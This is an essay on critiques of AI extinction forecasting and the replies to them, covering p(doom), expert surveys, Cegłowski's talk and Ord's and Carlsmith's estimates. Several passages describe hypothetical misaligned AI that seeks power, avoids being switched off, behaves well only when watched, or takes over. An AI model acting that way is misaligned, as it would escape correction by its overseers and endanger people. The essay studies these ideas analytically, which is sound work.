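# Critiques of AI doom forecasting as speculative and insular, and the replies to them

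## What the critics object to, and whom they mean

AI doom forecasting is the practice of putting a probability, a date or a detailed scenario on the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Risk researchers call this an existential risk. The practice developed among a few writers on the internet in the 2000s, and by 2026 senior staff at leading AI companies were doing it too. Published probabilities range from below 0.01% to above 99%. Critics object that such numbers go beyond the evidence, that the people who produce them mostly read and cite one another, and that many of these people have never done AI research.

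In the blog post *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (11 November 2026), Alex Wennerberg described asking, at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why campaigners against extinction from AI seem so disconnected from campaigners against data centres. The audience laughed. Wennerberg concluded that very few people outside a small "rationalist-adjacent" community take the extinction forecasts seriously. The post asks why the forecasters have so much trouble convincing others that they are sincere, and takes no position on whether the forecasts are true.

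The mixed group Wennerberg had in mind includes the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress; Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher; Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic; and Stop AI, a protest group some of whose members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI. The complaint that the forecasters are outsiders to AI does not apply to Hubinger. Their estimates also cover different outcomes. Shlegeris gave about a 20% chance that within a year AI leaves an ordinary person dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage, while Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade.

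### The communities

"Rationalist" in this dispute refers to a network of writers and readers, and has little to do with the philosophical school. In *Rat Traps*, an essay on the state of rationalist writing in 2024, Han traces the network to the comments of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases that is now the economist Robin Hanson's own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, started the forum LessWrong in 2009 as a place to practise "applied rationality", and The Sequences, a long series of Yudkowsky's posts, became its founding texts. Other leading contributors later started their own blogs. Most of these blogs had no institutional backing, and Yudkowsky is self-taught and did not finish high school. The network was preoccupied with AI from early on.

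Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good with their money and careers. It overlaps with the rationalist community and funds much of the work on AI safety. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animal welfare instead, so membership doesn't reliably indicate what someone thinks about AI.

"AI safety" is harder to define because researchers use it in two senses. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a broad sense, which covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from a narrower sense, which mainly covers catastrophes that future systems might cause. The broad sense includes work on biased algorithms and privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad sense but show that many researchers and organisations talk and act as if only catastrophe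 counted. When critics of doom forecasts speak of the AI safety community, they nearly always mean the people and organisations trying to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, many of whom have ties to LessWrong or effective altruism.

### What the number is a number of

The usual shorthand for a doom forecast is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as LessWrong slang and spread to newspapers and podcasts in 2023. It refers to a subjective probability, which expresses a degree of belief. An insurer who gives a house a 0.3% chance of burning down this year can draw on records of many thousands of houses, but someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of extinction has no comparable records and is reporting their own judgment of the arguments and evidence.

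Even as a report of belief, a p(doom) figure is often hard to interpret. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, pointed out that one person may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, another the chance over 80 to 200 years, and a third the chance that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), assuming that it does arrive. A commenter on King's post imagined an exchange in which Alice gives 90% as the chance that humans lose control of their future, and Bob gives 5% as the chance that AI kills them. Bob also thinks loss of control is very likely, so the two agree about the future but believe they are 85 points apart.

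Yudkowsky, whom many people associate with high estimates, dislikes the practice too. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people trade these numbers like astrological signs, and that two people with the same number may have completely different pictures of how things would go. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues for continuing to ask, because most people have never heard the arguments, and from an honest answer to "how likely is it?" they at least learn that someone is worried and have a reason to ask why. This is a reasonable defence of using the number to open a conversation, but it gives no reason to treat the number as a measurement.

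### Ability, date and catastrophe

Separating three forecasts clears up much of the confusion: what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, and whether catastrophe follows. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make all three in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the post that prompted Wennerberg's question. They define a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an ability reached roughly when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They forecast that this will probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also claim that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. A reader could agree that such a system will arrive in 2027 and still reject the claim about danger, or accept that claim but think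 the system is decades away.

If a catastrophe of this sort requires the ability, the probabilities combine by multiplication:

P(catastrophe by 2035) = P(ability by 2035) × P(catastrophe by 2035, given the ability)

Suppose one forecaster thinks superintelligence is 90% likely by 2035 and would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, while another thinks it is 10% likely by then and would have a 90% chance of causing catastrophe. Both report a p(doom) of 9%, even though they disagree sharply about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. If superintelligence arrived early in the period and they learned nothing else, the first would move to about 10% and the second to about 90%.

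Dates need the same care, because people who talk about AI "timelines" may be timing different things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six: a system with some particular ability, effects in the physical world, the automation of AI research, a point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and the death of every human being. Some of these could be years apart. A year given on its own can also mislead. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later.

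People can check forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, before any catastrophe happens. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what had happened and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A later update, using data up to July, put the figure nearer 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but they had written them down in advance, and others can repeat the exercise. The result bears on the first term of the multiplication but barely changes the second, the chance of catastrophe given the ability.

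### The charge of speculation

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the charge of speculation about as strongly as anyone has. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They were criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will acquire alien aims and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect. Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory that makes checkable predictions about the weaker systems already in use, not for evidence from a hostile superintelligence, which nobody could supply. In their view, the book offers parables instead. The book argues that a chatbot's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its real aims, since training rewarded it for seeming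 friendly. They replied that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since the colleague might be planning to poison everyone.

Readers who disagreed replied in the Effective Altruism Forum comments that some of these arguments have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. They are right that a lack of present examples does not refute such an argument. But logic of this kind can show that a danger is possible, and perhaps that it would stay hidden until late, without justifying the 95% probability that the critics object to.

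Useful evidence here would include predictions about existing systems made in advance, a record of whether forecasters lower their estimates when those predictions fail, and some sign that people working separately from the same facts reach similar figures. If all of this evidence went against the forecasters, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were right in their 2024 argument that extinction probabilities have no sound basis, the risk would be unknown. There would be no grounds for putting it at 20% or at zero.

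### The charge of insularity

Han complains that the rationalist blogs form an "ouroboric citation circle", in which the blogs cite one another and everyone interprets the same few founding texts. Han also sees "community capture", in which members earn standing by showing how much attention they can give to the group's pet topics, and causes that began as curiosities come to look serious. The essay covers the whole genre, including self-help and explainers of Bayes' theorem, so it is indirect evidence about AI forecasts. King's post addresses them more directly. Writing for people who want to reduce the risk, King thought that many had begun to use a high p(doom) as an in-group signal, and that this was corrupting discussion of the real probabilities. King also labelled the post "complete speculation".

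Insularity matters because agreement is evidence only to the extent that people reached it separately. If 50 people put the chance of doom at 20%, their agreement is stronger evidence when each weighed the question alone than when all of them took the figure from the same handful of essays. In the second case, an onlooker learns little beyond what the essays contain. Researchers can look into this by tracing who cites whom, finding out whether doubters leave or never join, and giving outsiders the same arguments and enough time to reach their own conclusions.

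Critics cannot determine whether the forecast of AI doom is true by showing that the community behind it is closed. Such evidence removes a reason to believe the forecast but doesn't give a reason to believe the opposite. A closed community can still be right, and Han credits this one with grasping how serious COVID-19 would be while most of the world played it down.

### The charge of missing expertise

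Critics disagree about which expertise is missing. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, wanted people with engineering experience to judge what the technology can do, and objected when Yudkowsky dismissed newer critics as latecomers. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Either complaint may be fair to particular people, but applying both would disqualify nearly everyone who has something to say.

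The LessWrong user who reposted Yudkowsky's thread made a similar move from the other side, calling it "pretty silly" to defer to mainstream AI experts about doom, since so many of them were clearly paying little attention to the arguments. That may well be true of many experts, but this reasoning also lets a community discount outside disagreement without having to address it, as one would expect if the insularity charge were correct.

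Credentials are a rough guide to the quality of forecasts. Newport had argued that AI progress was stalling well short of superintelligence, but by November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated, in figures that Lifland and colleagues relied on, that Anthropic was advancing at about twice the historical rate. It would be more useful to know whether skill at building AI carries over to predicting its effects, and whether qualified people who have studied the arguments give different numbers from unqualified ones. It is also sensible to judge individual claims instead of the people making them. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, did this in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus accepted Coxon as a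 witness to what people inside those companies think, but treated other things he said as speculative or beyond his expertise.

People who have worked through the arguments can mostly ignore whether the forecasters are insular or lack expertise. These criticisms matter much more to people who believe in a 20% risk because clever people say so, since they have very little else to go on. Most of the public is in that position.

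### What a Hacker News thread can show

Many of these objections appear on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and technology workers run by the investment firm Y Combinator. Users post links, comment under names they choose, and vote comments up or down. The site is useful for seeing how technically minded readers outside the AI safety community react to doom forecasts, though some of its users belong to that community.

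One thread discussed *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a post that had appeared on LessWrong. A user with "throwaway" in the account name complained of "so much bikeshedding and armchair expertise" in the field, using programmers' slang for arguing over trivial details. Another user asked whether this meant the people who say that superintelligence is near and could be apocalyptic, or the people pushing back. A hasty count would have included the complaint among criticisms of the forecasters, though its target was unclear. The page also didn't show whether the commenter was a machine-learning engineer or a student.

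The larger problem is that commenters select themselves. Suppose 1,000 people read a thread and 200 of them think doom forecasts are nonsense. If one in ten of those 200 comments, but only one in a hundred of the others does, the page will have 20 hostile comments and 8 others. Hostile readers are then 20% of the readership but write 71% of the comments. If the rates were reversed, the same readership would look friendly, and nobody outside the site knows the rates. Voting distorts the picture further by moving some comments to the top, where later readers see them first.

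An objection that recurs across threads, in different words and from different accounts, is still worth knowing about because forecasters will have to answer it when they address technical readers. Finding out how many programmers hold it would take a survey with a known sample.

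## 2000 to 2016: the charge that the people worrying are not AI researchers

Critics in the 2000s were mostly right that the people worried about AI were not AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, was self-taught. Nick Bostrom, who did most to bring the worry into universities, is a philosopher. It is harder to say whether this should count against their conclusions, and people argued about it for years.

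### A worry without a department

The idea had respectable origins. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, later described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design better machines sets off a runaway process. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine takeover called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

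The field then largely dropped the subject. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes how programs that did well in the laboratory failed at everyday tasks, and how researchers retreated to narrower problems such as vision and speech. Questions about what would happen if the researchers succeeded came to seem distant, even silly.

Outsiders took up those questions. Many of them met in the online discussion group of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation whose members hoped technology would abolish disease and death. Yudkowsky took part, and Bostrom joined in 1996. Most members wanted superintelligence to arrive, but Bostrom came to think more about what could go wrong. He introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He used arithmetic to argue that small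 risks matter. If there is even a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, he reasoned, then cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth vastly more than a billion present-day lives.

Academics had reasons to keep their distance. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the topic had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that serious people did not want to be mistaken for them. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer cited Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines and the geneticist Francis Collins's belief in the resurrection as examples of smart people believing things he finds preposterous. The field was also tiny. As late as August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute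 at about $1 million each.

AI researchers did look at the question once, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected president in 2007, gathered a group at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. Most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Nobody had written code that could substantially improve itself, and nobody knew whether intelligence could grow as Good had imagined. David McAllester, who headed the long-term panel, was less comfortable, and told Khatchadourian that claiming 99% certainty of being safe for fifty years "feels like hubris to me". The group decided that nobody could evaluate the danger without more technical work, and that nearer problems deserved the attention. It set these priorities without estimating the size of the risk.

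### Overpopulation on Mars

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar fears. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam objected that none of the three was an AI researcher. Naam, who acknowledged that he was not one either, quoted four AI researchers who were unworried. One of them, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of research, remarked that most people asking whether an AI might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, "or even computer scientists".

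Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison that people remember. In the interview published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he couldn't see how to work on them productively now. Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016.

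Ng claimed that the danger is remote and that early work on it is wasted. Many of the people who were worried accepted something close to the first claim. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but argued for starting research anyway because it would take several decades, as with climate change. Ng's comparison with Mars also assumes that the problem would build up slowly and visibly enough for the colonists to deal with it as it grew. Bostrom feared that a system might go from harmless to uncontrollable too quickly for that. If Bostrom was wrong about the speed, Ng's advice to wait was sensible.

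Some of the experts answered an argument Bostrom had not made. Ng said that AI was not on a path to sentience, and the computer scientist Michael Littman dismissed the idea of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Bostrom's argument requires only a capable system with a badly chosen goal, which would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off because both help with almost any goal. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, came closer to the real disagreement when he said that a smart computer need not have a will of its own. Bostrom could reply that the people who built the computer would give it its goal.

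### Alexander's list

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the strongest counterexample to the charge that the people worrying were not AI researchers. In essays from this period, he argued that AI would probably succeed, that unconstrained success would bring huge risks as well as huge benefits, and that researchers should therefore ask now how to avoid the risks. He thought they should treat control as a central problem of their field, as fusion researchers treat containing the reaction. He warned that machines more capable than humans, with values that do not match ours, might cause "species-ending problems".

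Russell also liked to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, and how Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about the limits of his own field. But AI experts have often been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, announced in 1957 that machines would reach human intelligence "in a visible future". Rutherford's mistake is a good reason to distrust flat denials, but it isn't evidence for any particular date or probability.

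Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered Naam directly in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that articles like Naam's kept quoting the same few sceptics, and responded with his own list of prestigious researchers. He included only those who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity (a point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours), extreme risk, or both. He named ten living researchers and added Turing and Good.

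The "and/or" matters, because it let in people who expected very powerful AI without much fearing it. Russell, McAllester and Steve Omohundro clearly thought there was a danger to prepare for, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that future AIs "will not be under our control" and that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. The others are weaker witnesses:

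- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected robots to replace us and welcomed them as our heirs.
- Jürgen Schmidhuber called Russell's concerns reasonable, and went on to describe a future of competing AIs.
- Marcus Hutter discussed a virtual society of intelligent agents in which the value of an individual life might suddenly drop.
- Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, thought superhuman AI might come within 20 or 30 years, and said of its effects only that he was not in the "super-optimistic camp".
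- For Murray Shanahan, Alexander relied on the publisher's description of a book that had not yet come out.

Turing expected machines to take control but did not say whether that would be bad. Alexander could have made a stronger case by quoting more of Good. He quotes Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention we need ever make, but omits the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to explain how people can control it.

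The statements on Alexander's list refute the claim that no real AI researcher took the risk seriously, as he intended. They can't show how common the worry was, because he chose people who held that view. None of the statements includes a probability of extinction.

Alexander claimed, more ambitiously, that the two camps hardly disagreed. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people should still think about it and design precautions. Horvitz had said much the same. In Alexander's account, both sides wanted a few bright people to start work and nobody to panic, and they really disagreed only about how soon to begin. This seems right about policy, but people who agree on funding a little research can still differ greatly on how likely the disaster is, and MIRI did not share LeCun's view that it was very unlikely.

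A similar problem affects the open letter that followed a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. A blogger pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015) that its signatories included LeCun, Etzioni, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But the letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a person could sign it without expecting a catastrophe.

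In the comments on Alexander's post, a reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people hopeful about life on Mars go into astrophysics. Alexander replied that critics could not dismiss the researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That position is logically consistent, but a critic who takes it can no longer appeal to what AI researchers think and has to argue about the risk itself.

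### Two surveys and a quarrel

Müller and Bostrom had already attempted a proper count of opinions rather than a list of names. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 replies. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and within thirty.

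The last main question was about harm. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies / people asked | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of far superhuman machines within 30 years of that | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
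|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Artificial General Intelligence conferences | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 / 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 / 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom added the 18% for "extremely bad" to 13% for "on balance bad", and reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome. Several things are wrong with taking this as the opinion of the field. More than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. In the other two groups, the average probability of an existential catastrophe was only about 7%. The abstract also ties the one in three chance to the arrival of superintelligence, although the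 question was about high-level machine intelligence. The 18% is an average of people's probabilities, but Slashdot's *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* presented it to programmers as 18% of experts.

People who thought the subject was nonsense may also have declined to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused in writing, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom checked for this by pressing 28 people who had not answered, but only three then replied. On average, those three didn't expect human-level machines any later than the others did, but three replies are too few to show much. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex in 2017 that the survey had drawn too heavily on futurist conferences.

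Etzioni agreed and ran his own poll. In March 2016 the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

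Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two groups together and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also quoted an anonymous fellow who was tempted to call Bostrom the "Donald Trump" of AI.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts only about a date and had inferred from their answers that there was no threat to humanity. Russell had filled in the poll himself and ticked "more than 25 years". Bostrom, too, thought the experts in his survey gave too little weight to later dates. Dafoe and Russell asked whether we should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years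 away.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed, and a rough check supports this. The typical top-cited author in Müller and Bostrom's survey saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and an even chance that far superhuman machines would follow within another 30 years. Someone with those views would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey, as would someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 or in the year 3000. Only the answer "never" bears on the risk, because superintelligence poses no danger if it is never built. A quarter of the fellows chose that answer, and Dafoe and Russell responded only with a joke that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

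Their strongest figure also needs careful reading. They said that more than half of the top-cited researchers gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom's paper reports only averages for this question, though the raw data is online. The group had 29 people, so more than half means about 15, and "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment. The figure supports the modest claim that many leading researchers saw a real chance of harm, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

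Etzioni apologised in November for printing the Trump comparison, and otherwise held his ground, adding that "time will tell".

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, went back to Müller and Bostrom's question about dates with a larger and less self-interested sample. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Among readers of a news website it was 2039, almost exactly what Müller and Bostrom had found. So the critics were right that the earlier sample was unrepresentative. AI has advanced so fast since then, however, that the earlier dates now look like the better guess, which is awkward for anyone who thought mainstream experts were the safer guide. (Later surveys by the research group AI Impacts reached many more researchers and asked them about extinction.)

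### Building and forecasting

Building a technology and predicting its effects on the world are different skills. The engineers who built the first car engines had no special insight into suburbs or traffic jams. Yet these exchanges rested on an assumption that the people who build AI know best what it will do to the world. Etzioni partly conceded the difference when he wrote that assessing risk is a statistical exercise for actuaries, not philosophers, a standard that a poll of AI researchers also fails to meet.

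Even people who build AI can misjudge their own field. According to Khatchadourian, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted in October 2014 that machines would need at least twenty years to be able to describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that captioned photographs. Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. Legg, by contrast, had forecast a boom in AI around 2020 followed by a decade of rapid progress, and that forecast has held up well. Both men were experts, so an onlooker could not have decided whom to believe on expertise alone.

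This reply only partly helps the worriers, because if building AI doesn't qualify a person to forecast its effects, neither does writing philosophy or running a forum. Some steps in Bostrom's argument also depend on technical questions, such as whether a program could repeatedly rewrite itself without breaking. The doubts of the researchers at Asilomar deserved more weight on those questions than the confidence of people who had never built such a program.

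### The idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the most widely shared version of the outsider critique at a conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. Like Yudkowsky, he was not an AI researcher, and he did not rely on credentials. His talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, began with the premises he thought Bostrom needed: that minds exist and run on ordinary physics, that minds much smarter than ours are possible, that computers still have a lot of room to improve, that an artificial mind would work at their speed, and that such a mind would want to make itself smarter, whatever else it wanted.

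Cegłowski first disputed the substance of this argument. He argued that intelligence may not be a single quantity that one can increase, and that it may not confer power. Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus. He also argued that complex minds probably have complex motives, which makes a brilliant machine devoted only to paper clips implausible. Human ability depends on a whole civilisation, so even the best chip designers could not make a chip on a desert island. Finally, the AI of 2016 worked by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and it had no obvious part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter.

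The cat example shows that intelligence does not guarantee control over a particular animal, but humans as a species decide where cats live and whether they breed. The objection about data and simple networks described the technology of the day fairly, but it held only if later systems could not help design their successors.

In the second half of the talk, which is the part people remember, Cegłowski asked the audience to imagine strangers in robes at the door who say that a UFO is coming and argue for it so well that nobody can find the flaw. Taking the "inside view" means weighing their arguments, while taking the "outside view" means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and concluding that this is a cult however good the arguments sound. He thought AI worriers looked similar from outside, with a god to build or fear, an urgent deadline, a need for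 money and, by his count, four routes to immortality. He said they multiplied enormous numbers by tiny probabilities until no other cause mattered, and gained credit with one another for outlandish conclusions. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment.

When Khatchadourian met Bostrom, the philosopher was wearing an ankle band with contact details for a company that would freeze his body after death.

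The outside view is a reasonable rule for people who know that a clever speaker can talk them into things, and Cegłowski said he was one of them. He took the idea partly from an essay by Alexander, who had noticed that he found each crackpot history convincing until he read the next. Most groups that announce the end of the world are wrong, so a listener who can't find the flaw in an argument may still do well to bet that it has one. But many of Cegłowski's outside-view points are about what the belief does to the people who hold it, and the fact that a belief makes people grandiose doesn't show that it is false.

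The outside view also depends on which group one compares the worriers with. Cegłowski opened with the physicists who asked, before the first atomic test, whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Their question must have sounded mad to outsiders too, but Cegłowski called it a legitimate concern. The physicists settled it by calculation because they understood the nuclear reactions well. Nobody had a comparable theory of machine intelligence, so neither Bostrom nor Cegłowski could settle the question of AI risk that way.

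MIRI published a point-by-point answer, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), which readers also shared on Hacker News. Programmers had been having much the same argument for some time. In the Slashdot discussion of May 2015, one commenter said that people might as well ask experts about an alien invasion, and another replied that nobody would have to build a superintelligence directly if an AI could be set to improve itself. Cegłowski's talk has lasted better than most of these exchanges, and Boing Boing was still recommending it nearly ten years later in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

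By the time Cegłowski spoke, however, the people worrying about AI included one who had written the standard textbook on the subject and another who had co-founded DeepMind. An argument based on how these people appear to outsiders has to change when their appearance does, and by 2026 some critics were making the opposite complaint, that the people sounding the alarm worked for the AI industry.

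## 2017 to early 2023: probabilities are attached, and insiders question them

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued at length that a powerful AI could destroy humanity, but he did not say how likely this was. Others soon estimated the probability. Some of the most careful criticism of the arguments and those estimates came from people who also took the danger seriously.

### Garfinkel and the classic arguments

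Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, gave a talk in 2018 called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" He set out his doubts more fully in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists. He thought many people had changed careers because of a few texts that hardly anyone had tried to criticize in detail.

Garfinkel doubted the sudden leap in ability that Bostrom feared. If ability grows more gradually, engineers will meet the same faults in weaker systems first and have a chance to fix them. He also thought the classic arguments moved too easily from what is possible to what is likely. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, and that most goals would give a machine reasons to gather resources and power. But engineers do not pick goals at random. Most ways of assembling aircraft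 parts produce something that cannot fly, but that is very weak evidence about whether airliners can. In machine learning, a system also acquires its goals and its abilities in the same training, so its makers have a good chance of noticing a bad goal while they are still making the system useful.

That last point depends on bad goals being visible during training. Bostrom's worst case was a system that behaves well because it knows people are watching, and Garfinkel's argument makes that case less likely but doesn't rule it out.

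### Ord's one in ten

The best-known number of the period came from Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. *The Precipice* (2020) gave a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord reached this figure by judgement, starting from the rough view among AI researchers that machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at almost everything within the century. He added that nobody should be shocked if such machines then took over our future. His figures imply a chance of about one in five that catastrophe follows once the machines exist, but he did not calculate that part. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%.

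A reader who thinks one in ten is wrong cannot tell from the number which of Ord's beliefs to dispute.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to solve this problem by breaking the forecast into steps. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the work on AI safety. It covers catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

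1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what power over people would do for those plans (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). Carlsmith left 20% for the possibility that collections of narrower tools would do the same work.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
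4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%). Carlsmith pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so this is a big further step.
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The chance that all six happen is the product:

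0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, but small changes in them make a large difference to the result. If we cut each by a fifth, so that 65% becomes 52% and 40% becomes 32%, the product falls to about 1.3%. If we raise each by a fifth and cap the last at 100%, it rises to about 13%, ten times as high. Yet hardly anyone could defend choosing 40% over 32% on a question like the third. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave about 1% and about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

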